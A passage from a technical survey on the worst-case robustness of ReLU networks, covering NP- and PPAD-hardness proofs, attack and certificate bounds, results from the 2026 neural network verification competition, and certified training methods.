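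Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, with output zero. Once we know the state of every unit, the output is a linear function of the input, and if U is a polyhedron, linear programming finds its maximum over the perturbations that produce those states. The difficulty is the number of combinations of states, which can be as high as 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 ReLUs, although many may never occur.

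Two results confirm that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that without ReLUs the question reduces to a single linear program. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that it can also be answered in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound while the rest of the network grows.

### A logical formula written as a network

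The hardness proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a neural network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each listing three variables or their negations, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

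*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proposed the reduction from 3-SAT to networks, but its proof had a gap. A network input z can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof added a small group of units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. These units computed max(0, ε − z) + max(0, z − 1 + ε), and the proof required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every z between 0 and 1 meets this requirement (for example, when ε is small, z = 2ε gives 0). Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and then simplified the network to one hidden layer.

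Their construction is short enough to work through. Take the formula

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

Give the network one input zᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. For each clause, add up the values of its entries, counting 1 − zᵢ for a negated variable:

s₁ = z₁ + z₂ + z₃, s₂ = (1 − z₁) + z₂ + (1 − z₃), s₃ = (1 − z₂) + z₃ + z₄.

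The network's output is

N(z) = |z₁ − ½| + … + |z₄ − ½| − max(0, 1 − s₁) − max(0, 1 − s₂) − max(0, 1 − s₃).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), and each clause takes one, so the network has 11 in total. The absolute values add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A clause subtracts nothing if at least one of its entries is true, and subtracts 1 if all three are false. The output therefore reaches 2 exactly when the inputs form an assignment that satisfies the formula, such as (1, 0, 0, 0).

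This is a standard robust constraint, requiring N(z) ≤ 1.5 throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the nominal input (½, ½, ½, ½), where N = 0. The constraint fails because N is 2 at (1, 0, 0, 0), but an attack can easily miss this. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the first clause fails and the output is 1, and no small step raises it. As z₁ increases from 0, the output stays at exactly 1 until z₁ passes ½, and then starts to climb. An attack that stops at the origin would return 1, which is below the limit.

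For a formula with n variables, the same construction gives a maximum of n/2 if some assignment satisfies the formula and a lower maximum otherwise. A fast method for computing the inner maximum of every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction uses only one hidden layer and one output, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange also show that it remains hard when every weight and bias must be either zero, one fixed positive value or one fixed negative value.

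Failure and success also differ in how easily one can prove them. A single violating input proves that a constraint fails. Katz and colleagues overlooked that this input might need too many digits to write down, but Sälzer and Lange proved that if any violating input exists, then one with a short description exists. Bollig shows that deciding whether a constraint holds for every input is one of the hardest problems in the class coNP. If, as complexity theorists expect, true statements of this kind do not always have short proofs, then some robust networks have no certificate of reasonable length in any proof system.

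### Approximating the maximum

An approximate maximum was enough for the quadratic constraints, where it came with the π/2 guarantee, but no such guarantee is possible for networks in general unless P = NP. A short calculation with the 3-SAT network shows why.

Suppose no assignment satisfies the formula, and let dᵢ be the distance from zᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The absolute values then add up to n/2 minus the sum of all the dᵢ. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment, which must fail some clause. Before the rounding, the three entries of that clause had values equal to their distances dᵢ, so the clause subtracts at least 1 minus those three distances. Adding this up, N(z) is at most n/2 − 1 for every z. (This assumes that each clause contains three different variables.)

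The maximum is therefore either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, and any method that always estimated it with an error below ½ would solve 3-SAT. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000, so no fixed error is achievable in general. No fixed percentage error is achievable either. If one more ReLU turns the output into max(0, N − n/2 + 1), the maximum is 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for any other, so a method that is accurate to within any factor would have to distinguish the two cases and would again solve 3-SAT.

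Users often want to know instead how large a perturbation must be to change the network's answer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies this smallest radius for the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all inputs. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the radius to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for a network with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so on some networks of roughly this size, a polynomial-time method that never overstates the radius can certify only about a ninth of it.

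The proof starts from the set cover problem: given a collection of sets, choose as few as possible that together contain every element. If the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the first and last cover all four elements. The network has one input per set, and all inputs start at 0. Its output becomes positive only when every element belongs to at least one set whose input is switched on. Switching an input from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the ℓ₁ norm, so the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the output positive gives the number of sets in the smallest cover. Because inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, a set counts as chosen only when its input exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. The norm is therefore slightly inexact as a count, but the relative error vanishes as d grows. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate within the same logarithmic factor.

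### Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

A hardness theorem shows only that every fast method fails on some network. That network might encode a logic puzzle, which people don't train networks to do, so the inner maximum could still be easy to compute for all trained networks. Similarly, 3-SAT is NP-complete, but software solves many large 3-SAT formulas from industry.

Some evidence supports this objection. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The solver splits the problem in two whenever it has to decide whether a ReLU is on or off. In these tests the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300, because it never had to decide for many of the ReLUs. The solver also tried to prove a stronger property, that similar inputs anywhere in the input space give similar outputs, but it could do so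 only on small networks. This proof requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region.

Weng and colleagues compared fast lower bounds on the radius with exact values on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. For two layers of 20 units, the fast method certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, and the true value was 0.078. For three layers, the figures were 0.023 and 0.068. The true values were about 2.5 and 3 times the bounds, which is close enough for the bounds to be usable. With four layers of 1,024 units, the certified radius fell to 0.008, while the best attack required a perturbation of 0.130. Exact solvers could not handle this network, so the true radius is known only to lie between those two values, which differ by a factor of about 16.

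The radius that can be certified also depends on how the network was trained. Weng and colleagues' method certified a radius of 0.147 for one type of error in a three-layer network trained on adversarial examples, compared with 0.018 for the same architecture after ordinary training. Part of the increase must come from greater robustness, since a certified radius can never exceed the true one, but part may come from the network being easier to analyse.

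The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who reads the theorems as predictions about particular networks. A certificate is still needed, because no one has described trained networks precisely enough to exclude the hard cases, and good results on one network give no guarantee for the next. Optimisation adds a further problem, because an optimiser that relies on an attack favours parameters θ for which the attack returns a low value. That value may be low because the network is robust or because its bad perturbations are hard to find, so the search can lead towards the networks on which the attack is weakest.

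### Settling for a local min-max point

If finding the global maximum is infeasible, a weaker goal is a local equilibrium, which is a pair (x, u) where moving x alone by at most r cannot lower the objective by more than ε, and moving u alone by at most r cannot raise it by more than ε. This is analogous to ordinary non-convex minimisation, where practitioners rarely find the global minimum but do find points that no small step improves.

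How hard this is depends on r. Suppose f changes by at most G per unit of distance and its gradient by at most L. If r is below ε/G, every point qualifies, because no move that short can change f by more than ε. If r is below √(2ε/L), a local equilibrium always exists. With G = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, these thresholds are 0.01 and about 0.14. If r is comparable to the size of the region, an equilibrium may not exist, and *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

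Their main result concerns the middle range, where a solution always exists. They show that finding one is PPAD-complete when linear constraints limit the two sides jointly. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but finding it may take very long. Its model problem is a maze of one-way corridors. Every room has at most one corridor in and at most one out, and you start in a room with a way out but no way in. Following the corridors can never bring you back to a room you have visited, because that room would need an extra way in. The maze is finite, so your path must end somewhere. The task is to find the end of any path, other than your starting room. A short program tells you which rooms adjoin the one you are in. With 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, walking to the end could take longer than the age of the universe, and no one knows a shortcut that works for every maze.

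A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. The class includes finding Nash equilibria of games and fixed points of continuous functions, and decades of research have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for either. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because P = NP would make every PPAD problem solvable in polynomial time, while PPAD problems might be solvable in polynomial time even if P and NP differ.

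Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. A method that can only query the value and gradient of f at chosen points can need exponentially many queries in the dimension, even when L, G and 1/ε grow only polynomially. By contrast, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum using on the order of L/ε queries.

Minimisation alone is easier because each improving step lowers the objective f, so the method can't return to an earlier point, and the value of f shows how much progress it has made. When a minimiser and a maximiser take turns, they can return to where they started even though each step improves f for the side that takes it. Suppose x and u are each 0 or 1, and f is 1 if x = u and 0 otherwise. From (0, 0), the minimiser switches x to 1 and f falls to 0. The maximiser then switches u to 1 and f returns to 1. The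 minimiser switches x back to 0, and the maximiser does the same with u, which returns them to (0, 0).

### Coupled constraints are a different requirement

The joint limits in the 2020 theorem, known as coupled constraints, have the same form as robust constraints, g(x,u) ≤ 0. But a robust constraint limits the decision x, which must satisfy the inequality for every u in U, whereas a coupled constraint limits the pair (x,u) and so reduces the set of perturbations the adversary can choose from.

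In the earlier example, ax ≤ 10 with a between 0.9 and 1.1, treating the inequality as a robust constraint rules out x = 10, because a = 1.1 gives 11. A coupled constraint would allow x = 10 and instead prevent the adversary from choosing any a above 1. A designer who writes a safety limit as a coupled constraint in a min-max problem therefore excludes the perturbations that would violate the limit.

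Coupling alone can also make the problem hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) simplified the 2020 proof in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*. They start with the problem of finding a point z in a box at which a given vector field F(z) = Dz + c allows no improving move, meaning that F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every other z′ in the box. They prove that this problem is PPAD-hard, because a fast method for it would also find Nash equilibria in a class of games for which that task is PPAD-hard. They then set f(x,u) = (x − u)·F(x) and require x and u to stay close together. The gradient in x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − u, which the constraint keeps small, and the gradient in u is −F(x). Both sides therefore follow the same field F, and a local equilibrium solves the original box problem. This f is only quadratic in x and linear in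 u. If each side can have its own constraint that depends on the other's choice, the problem is PPAD-hard even when f is linear in each of x and u, a case that would be easy over fixed convex sets.

In most robust problems, U does not depend on x, so these proofs left the relevant case open. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled it in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when x and u each range freely over their own box and L, G, 1/ε and the range of f grow only polynomially with the dimension.

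Without a constraint to hold x and u together, the unwanted term in the gradient can be large. The new proof gets around this in three steps:

- It encodes a circuit of logic gates, itself a PPAD-hard puzzle, by pairing variables of the two sides. A pair that is far apart stands for 1 and a pair that is close together stands for 0.
- It makes many copies of each pair and adds a term Mᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ)² for each copy, with weights Mᵢ spread evenly from negative to positive. The unwanted term grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, so in some copies the weight nearly cancels it.
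- It places the vector-field problem inside each gate. If a pair that should be far apart stays close together, that pair solves the vector-field problem.

Every local equilibrium therefore solves either the circuit or the vector-field problem, and both are PPAD-hard.

The theorem applies directly to robust problems with a worst case in the objective, provided that f may be any smooth function. Like the NP-hardness results, it doesn't show that the loss functions of real networks contain such circuits. But unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no proof that assumes only smoothness can guarantee that gradient methods reach a solution in polynomial time.

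### A local equilibrium can hide a violation

Suppose a method does find a local equilibrium. The decision can still violate its constraint badly. Let

g(x,u) = xu − u³/3,

with x and u both between −2 and 2, and require g(x,u) ≤ 1 for every u. The derivatives are u with respect to x and x − u² with respect to u. Both are zero at (0, 0), so gradient steps that start there stay there. The value of g at that point is 0, comfortably below the limit. But at x = 0 the function is −u³/3, which reaches 8/3 at u = −2. The decision x = 0 exceeds the limit by 5/3.

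The point (0, 0) meets the definition that Daskalakis and colleagues use, because a move of length r in u raises g by at most r³/3, which is less than ε when r is small. The point is not a true local maximum in u, since any small negative u gives a higher value, so a method with some random noise would probably escape. But a stricter definition does not solve the problem. If g is replaced by xu − u² + u⁴, then u = 0 is a strict local maximum at x = 0, and changing x alone gives no improvement, because the function is zero for every x when u = 0. The true worst case at x = 0 is −4 + 16 = 12.

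In the cubic example, the candidates for the worst perturbation when x is positive are u = −2, where g is 8/3 − 2x; the stationary point u = √x, where g is ⅔x√x; and u = 2, where g is 2x − 8/3. The first two values are equal at x = 1, where both are 2/3 and the third is negative. The best decision is therefore x = 1, with a worst case of 2/3, which satisfies the limit. A method that stops at (0, 0) misses this feasible decision and reports an infeasible one as safe.

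### When gradient methods do have guarantees

Bernasconi and Castiglioni summarise the positive results as of early 2026. Many methods find approximate solutions in polynomial time if the problem is non-convex in x but concave in u. If it is also non-concave in u, the known guarantees either hold only near a solution or require additional structure.

Most of the useful structure makes the inner maximum findable by gradient ascent. Strong concavity requires g to curve downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, which gives a single maximum. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition drops concavity and requires only that

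½‖∇g(u)‖² ≥ μ × (maximum of g − g(u)).

The condition requires the slope to be steep wherever the value is far below the maximum, so gradient ascent cannot stall at a poor point. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of size 1/L raises g by at least ‖∇g‖²/(2L). By the condition, this increase is at least μ/L times the remaining gap to the maximum. With L/μ = 100, about 460 steps reduce the gap to 1% of its initial size.

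An inverse-Lipschitz condition can guarantee this property. Suppose g(u) = h(F(u)), where h is strongly concave and F is an invertible change of variables that keeps the distance between any two points at least c times what it was. The gradient of g is then at least c times as long as that of h, so g satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with μc² in place of μ, even if g is not concave.

The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition is weaker. Its local form applies only to points near one particular maximum and requires ‖∇g‖ to be at least a constant times the gap raised to a power p, where the gap is the difference between g at that maximum and g at the point. For −u⁴, the gap is u⁴ and the slope is 4|u|³, so p = ¾. Gradient ascent then slows near the maximum, and the gap after k steps is of order 1/k².

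| Assumption on g in the perturbation | What gradient ascent finds | Gap after k steps |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | a global maximum | order 1/k |
| Strongly concave | the only maximum | shrinks by a factor 1 − μ/L per step |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz | a global maximum | shrinks by a factor 1 − μ/L per step |
| Strongly concave after an inverse-Lipschitz change of variables | a global maximum | shrinks by a factor 1 − μc²/L per step |
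| Local Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz, with p between ½ and 1 | the nearby maximum, from a close enough start | order 1/k^(1/(2p−1)) |
| Smoothness only | a nearly stationary point | no bound |

All of these rates assume a smooth g. The rates in the three rows without ordinary concavity also assume that the search stays in the interior of U. When the search reaches the boundary, the condition has to hold for the projected step instead of the gradient, which is an extra assumption. This matters in practice because the worst perturbation of an image often lies on the boundary of the norm ball.

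For the first four rows, a solver can make the error τ of its worst-case oracle arbitrarily small, so it can test whether a decision is feasible. The outer problem may still be non-convex, in which case gradient steps on x reach only a stationary point of the worst-case value. If the worst-case perturbation is unique and changes smoothly with x, reducing the gradient norm to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² outer steps. The stationary point may violate the constraint, but the solver can detect the violation.

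Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy the stronger conditions. A ReLU network's output is linear on each piece of the input space, so it has no downward curvature there and can't be strongly concave. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition fails if the output has a flat region or a local maximum below its highest value. The 3-SAT network has both at (0, 0, 0, 0), as does any network in which enough units switch off together at an input other than the worst-case one. Smoothing the units does not help in general, because a smoothed version of the two-unit example still has two peaks of different heights.

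An inverse-Lipschitz change of variables is equally hard to justify. A classifier maps thousands of pixels to a handful of scores, so many images share the same scores and the map has no inverse. The condition might hold for another choice of variables, but one would have to prove it for each network.

The local Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition is realistic. Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved in the 1960s that every analytic function satisfies an inequality of this type near each of its stationary points, and networks with smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent are analytic. But the power p and the size of the neighbourhood are usually unknown, and the search may find a low maximum. The condition explains why attacks converge on real networks, but most of these networks do not satisfy the assumptions needed to turn an attack's result into a certificate.

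## Bounding the worst case from below and from above

No fast method computes the inner maximum of every neural network, so testers have to estimate it from below and above. An attack produces one perturbation, and the constraint's value there is at most the inner maximum. A certificate is a proved upper bound on the inner maximum. Suppose an attack reaches 3, a certificate gives 5, and the constraint limits the output to c. If c is below 3, the attack has found an input that violates the constraint. If c is 5 or more, the constraint holds. If c is at least 3 but below 5, these bounds don't determine whether the constraint holds.

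A tester who relies on the attack alone accepts every limit of 3 or more, including those below the true maximum, which the network violates. This can put an unsafe network into service. A tester who requires a certificate rejects every limit below 5, including some that the network meets, and in those cases sends a sound network back for retraining.

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to follow each method by hand. Let the nominal input be 0 and the output be

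N(δ) = ReLU(δ) + ReLU(−δ), with δ between −1 and 1.

This is |δ|, so the inner maximum is 1, reached at either end. The constraint N(δ) ≤ c holds in the worst case exactly when c is at least 1.

### Projected gradient ascent

The standard attack takes projected gradient steps uphill on the perturbation while θ stays fixed. Papers call it PGD.

1. Pick a random starting perturbation inside the norm ball.
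2. Compute the gradient of the constraint function, or of the loss, with respect to δ.
3. Take a short step uphill. For an ℓ∞ ball, attackers usually move every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back onto the ball.
5. After a fixed number of steps, restart from a new random point. Report the highest value from any run.

On the small network, a search that starts at δ = 0 never moves, because both ReLUs receive an input of exactly 0. The slope of a ReLU is undefined there, and common software sets it to 0. The search returns a maximum of 0, so a tester would accept a limit of 0.5, which the network violates at δ = 1. From any other start, the search climbs to the nearer end of the allowed range and finds the true maximum.

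Random starts solve this case because they almost never land on 0. They help less if ascent reaches the worst perturbation from only a small part of the ball.

Flat spots also mislead attacks on full-size networks. Researchers usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning and that is widely accepted as strong, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist attacks, lists the share of test images that each network still labels correctly under AutoAttack. One entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an already robust network to remove small variations in its internal signals. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it scored 75.28% against perturbations of up to 8/255 in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1). A stronger attack, which replaced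 the gradient of the added operation with that of a smoother function, cut the score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench shows a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel's survey, from July 2026, still gives the CIFAR-10 score as 75.28%.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and therefore an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. Even 73.10% is therefore only an upper bound on the share of images that this network labels correctly for every perturbation in the ball.

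### Interval bounds

The simplest certificate passes through the network from input to output and keeps a range for every number along the way.

1. Give each input entry a range with centre xᵢ and radius ε.
2. At a layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds b, compute the new centres as Wc + b and the new radii as |W|r. Here c and r are the old centres and radii, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, which allows for all the errors pushing in the same direction.
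3. At each ReLU, replace any negative end of the range with 0.
4. Continue to the output. The upper end of its range is the certificate.

The relevant outputs of a classifier are its margins, each of which is the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. If every margin has a positive lower bound, no perturbation in the ball can change the predicted label.

In the small network, each ReLU receives a range from −1 to 1 and outputs a range from 0 to 1, so the upper bound on the sum is 2. The sum cannot reach 2, because δ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the ranges do not record that both ReLUs depend on the same δ. The bound therefore does not prove that the network meets a limit of 1.5, even though it does. In deep networks this overestimate can grow from layer to layer, but the calculation takes only about as long as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

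### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input by trapping it between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input z can only be positive or only be negative, the ReLU is already linear. Otherwise z lies between some l < 0 and u > 0, and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The certificate then takes four steps:

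1. Find a range for every ReLU's input, either with intervals or by applying this method to the earlier layers.
2. Choose the two lines for each ReLU.
3. Start at the output and work backwards. Replace a ReLU with its upper line where its weight is positive and with its lower line where its weight is negative, until only a linear function of δ remains. This function is never below the output.
4. Maximise the linear function over the ball with the dual-norm formula.

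In the small network, the upper lines are (δ + 1)/2 and (−δ + 1)/2. They add up to 1 for every δ, so the bound is exact.

It is not always exact. An example is M(δ) = ReLU(δ) − ReLU(2δ − 1) on the same interval, which rises to ½ at δ = ½ and falls back to 0 at δ = 1. The first ReLU is at most (δ + 1)/2 and the second is at least α(2δ − 1). With α = 0, the bound on M is 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = ¼, the terms in δ cancel and the bound is ¾, the lowest that any α gives. Some verifiers choose the slope α by gradient steps, but even the best α leaves a limit of 0.6 unproved, although M never exceeds ½.

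### Branch and bound

To close the remaining gap, a verifier can use branch and bound, as the exact method of Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues does. For a network, the steps are:

1. Put the whole ball on a list of regions to check.
2. Take a region from the list and compute an upper bound on it, for instance by linear relaxation. If the bound is within the limit, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, search the region for a violation. If the search finds one, the constraint fails and the procedure stops.
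4. If it finds none, split the region in two and put both parts on the list. The split can cut the range of one input, or fix one ReLU as on in one part and off in the other.
5. When the list is empty, the constraint is proved.

Splitting the small network's range of δ at 0 makes even interval bounds exact. For δ between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. The other half is a mirror image, so the maximum is 1. The same split works for M. On the left half, both ReLUs output 0, so M is 0. On the right half, the first ReLU equals δ and the second is at least ½(2δ − 1), so M ≤ ½.

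| Method on N | Estimate of the maximum | Limits c it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from δ = 0 | 0 | accepts 0 ≤ c < 1, which N violates |
| Gradient ascent from any other start | 1 | none |
| Interval bounds | 2 | fails to prove 1 ≤ c < 2, which N meets |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | none |
| Intervals after splitting at 0 | 1 | none |

If the uncertainty set is a polyhedron, splitting on ReLUs always eventually determines whether a linear constraint holds, because fixing every ReLU leaves only linear programs. This can take exponentially many splits, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

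Other uncertainty sets need other ways of splitting. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who may change a few pixels by any amount. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. The method first bounds all of these choices together by taking the linear function from the relaxation and adding up the five largest contributions that single pixels can make. If this bound is too loose, one possible split has 784 cases, each allowing one named pixel and at most four others to change. Other splits name a group of pixels, so one case covers many choices. The method first tests a sample of cases to predict which splitting plan will finish soonest. With five pixels, it proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, while the best earlier verifier proved 42.5%. On convolutional networks,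 the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition tests how well such certificates work in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing, with no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so every benchmark counts equally.

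The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. The input must satisfy its specification exactly. If the output violates the limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not invalidate another tool's proof.

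A false proof is therefore penalised only if a rival finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed images on which PGD found a violation in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, so rivals were unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one could come from a better method or from a bug.

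The networks range from about a hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. The regular track has 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation, optimised slopes and branch and bound. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT came third by score and solved 2,679 instances.

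Three tools solved all 186 instances from the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. The 2017 checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Four tools also solved all 100 instances that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the winner solved all 18 instances on VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but failed on many instances with far smaller networks.

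One entry, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then linear relaxation without any branching, so its results give some idea of what branching adds. On a sentence-classifier benchmark of 1,080 instances, SuperSimple found violations in all 662 instances that have them, but proved the property in only 161 of the other 418. The two leading tools proved it in all 418.

The attack did much worse on SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples that PGD tends to miss. SuperSimple found none in the 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 45, so a tester who relied on SuperSimple's attack would have accepted at least 45 false properties. The winner gave its only wrong answer of the track on this benchmark. A certificate is a mathematical proof only if the software that produced it is correct, and the organisers aim in the longer term to require tools to output their proofs.

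### Training with each bound

Networks are easier to certify if they are trained for certification. Training methods differ in which estimate of the worst-case loss they minimise.

For each batch of examples, adversarial training attacks every input with a few PGD steps at the current θ, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and takes a gradient step on θ to lower the loss at the perturbed inputs. Because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, the method minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the resulting networks resist attacks far better than ordinary ones but come with no guarantee, and a stronger attack may still succeed.

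Certified training replaces the attack with a certificate. The usual classification loss falls as any margin rises, so evaluating it at the lower bounds of all the margins gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If training makes this upper bound low enough, it certifies the network's robustness. The most successful methods use interval bounds, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), which is surprising because these are the loosest bounds. A likely reason is that training can change the network so that more ReLUs stay on or off throughout the ball. This makes the interval bounds tighter but leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

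Training is unstable if it starts with the full interval loss, so IBP begins with ordinary training. It then raises ε gradually over many passes through the data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. A variant, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers and linear relaxation for the final bound.

More recent methods mix the two estimates. MTL-IBP minimises

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss),

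where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. If the attack reaches a loss of 1 on some image and intervals give 2, the mixture with α = 0.1 is 1.1. The true worst-case loss lies between 1 and 2, so some α would match it exactly, but that α is unknown and differs from image to image. SABR runs an attack, draws a smaller box around the perturbation it finds, and computes intervals for that box alone. Neither loss is a valid bound. This does no harm, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

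Kaulen and colleagues tuned four of these methods with the same budget of 300 trials per benchmark and compared the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. The older methods did better than their reputation suggested. For example, better tuning raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points at radius 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best set of trade-offs, and progress since the first interval-based methods has been marginal. At smaller radii, SABR did better on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. They also found that the field's habit of tuning on the test images inflates results, since every method did worse when tuned on separate images.

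### Sixty thousand certificates

For the competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is the standard convolutional network in this field, and TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the network's label is correct and proved to stay the same throughout the ball. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. If the timeouts are the only unresolved images, this sum is the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

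| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Timeouts | Certified accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 658 (6.58%) | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 134 (1.34%) | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 132 (1.32%) | 34.60% | 35.92% |
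| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 236 (2.36%) | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 401 (4.01%) | 28.35% | 32.36% |

In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) timed out. The timeouts matter most for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's. The wide network could still be more robust, because 14.33% of its images remain undecided.

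The competition used 60 images, ten per network, and deliberately included many hard ones, 18 of which had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. The winner solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so the proofs are the difficult part here.

Kaulen presents verification time as a major bottleneck for certified training, but his paper with Shavit and Hoos shows that a 100-second limit ranks methods on CIFAR-10 the same as a 1,000-second limit. For MTL-IBP at radius 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. The longer limit is more useful to someone who needs an answer about a particular image.

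### The gap between attacked and certified accuracy

RobustBench's main tracks, as Bunzel lists them, cover only one of the table's three settings, CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The leading network on that track is a WideResNet-94-16, which is much larger than CNN-7 and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The best certified accuracy in the table at this radius is 35.49%, about 38 points below the AutoAttack figure.

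The two figures belong to different networks, so their difference does not measure the slack between attacks and certificates. CNN-7 mislabels 42.81% of the images without any perturbation, and the verifier found a perturbation that changes the label for a further 20.36%. That leaves at most 1.34 points of slack, so a faster verifier would barely raise its score. For the WideResNet, the attack result alone is consistent with any true value from 0 to 73.71%. A value near 0 seems unlikely, given how much effort attackers have made and that the correction to MeanSparse was only about two points. But SoundnessBench shows that PGD can completely miss violations that were deliberately hidden, so failed attacks do not establish a lower bound.

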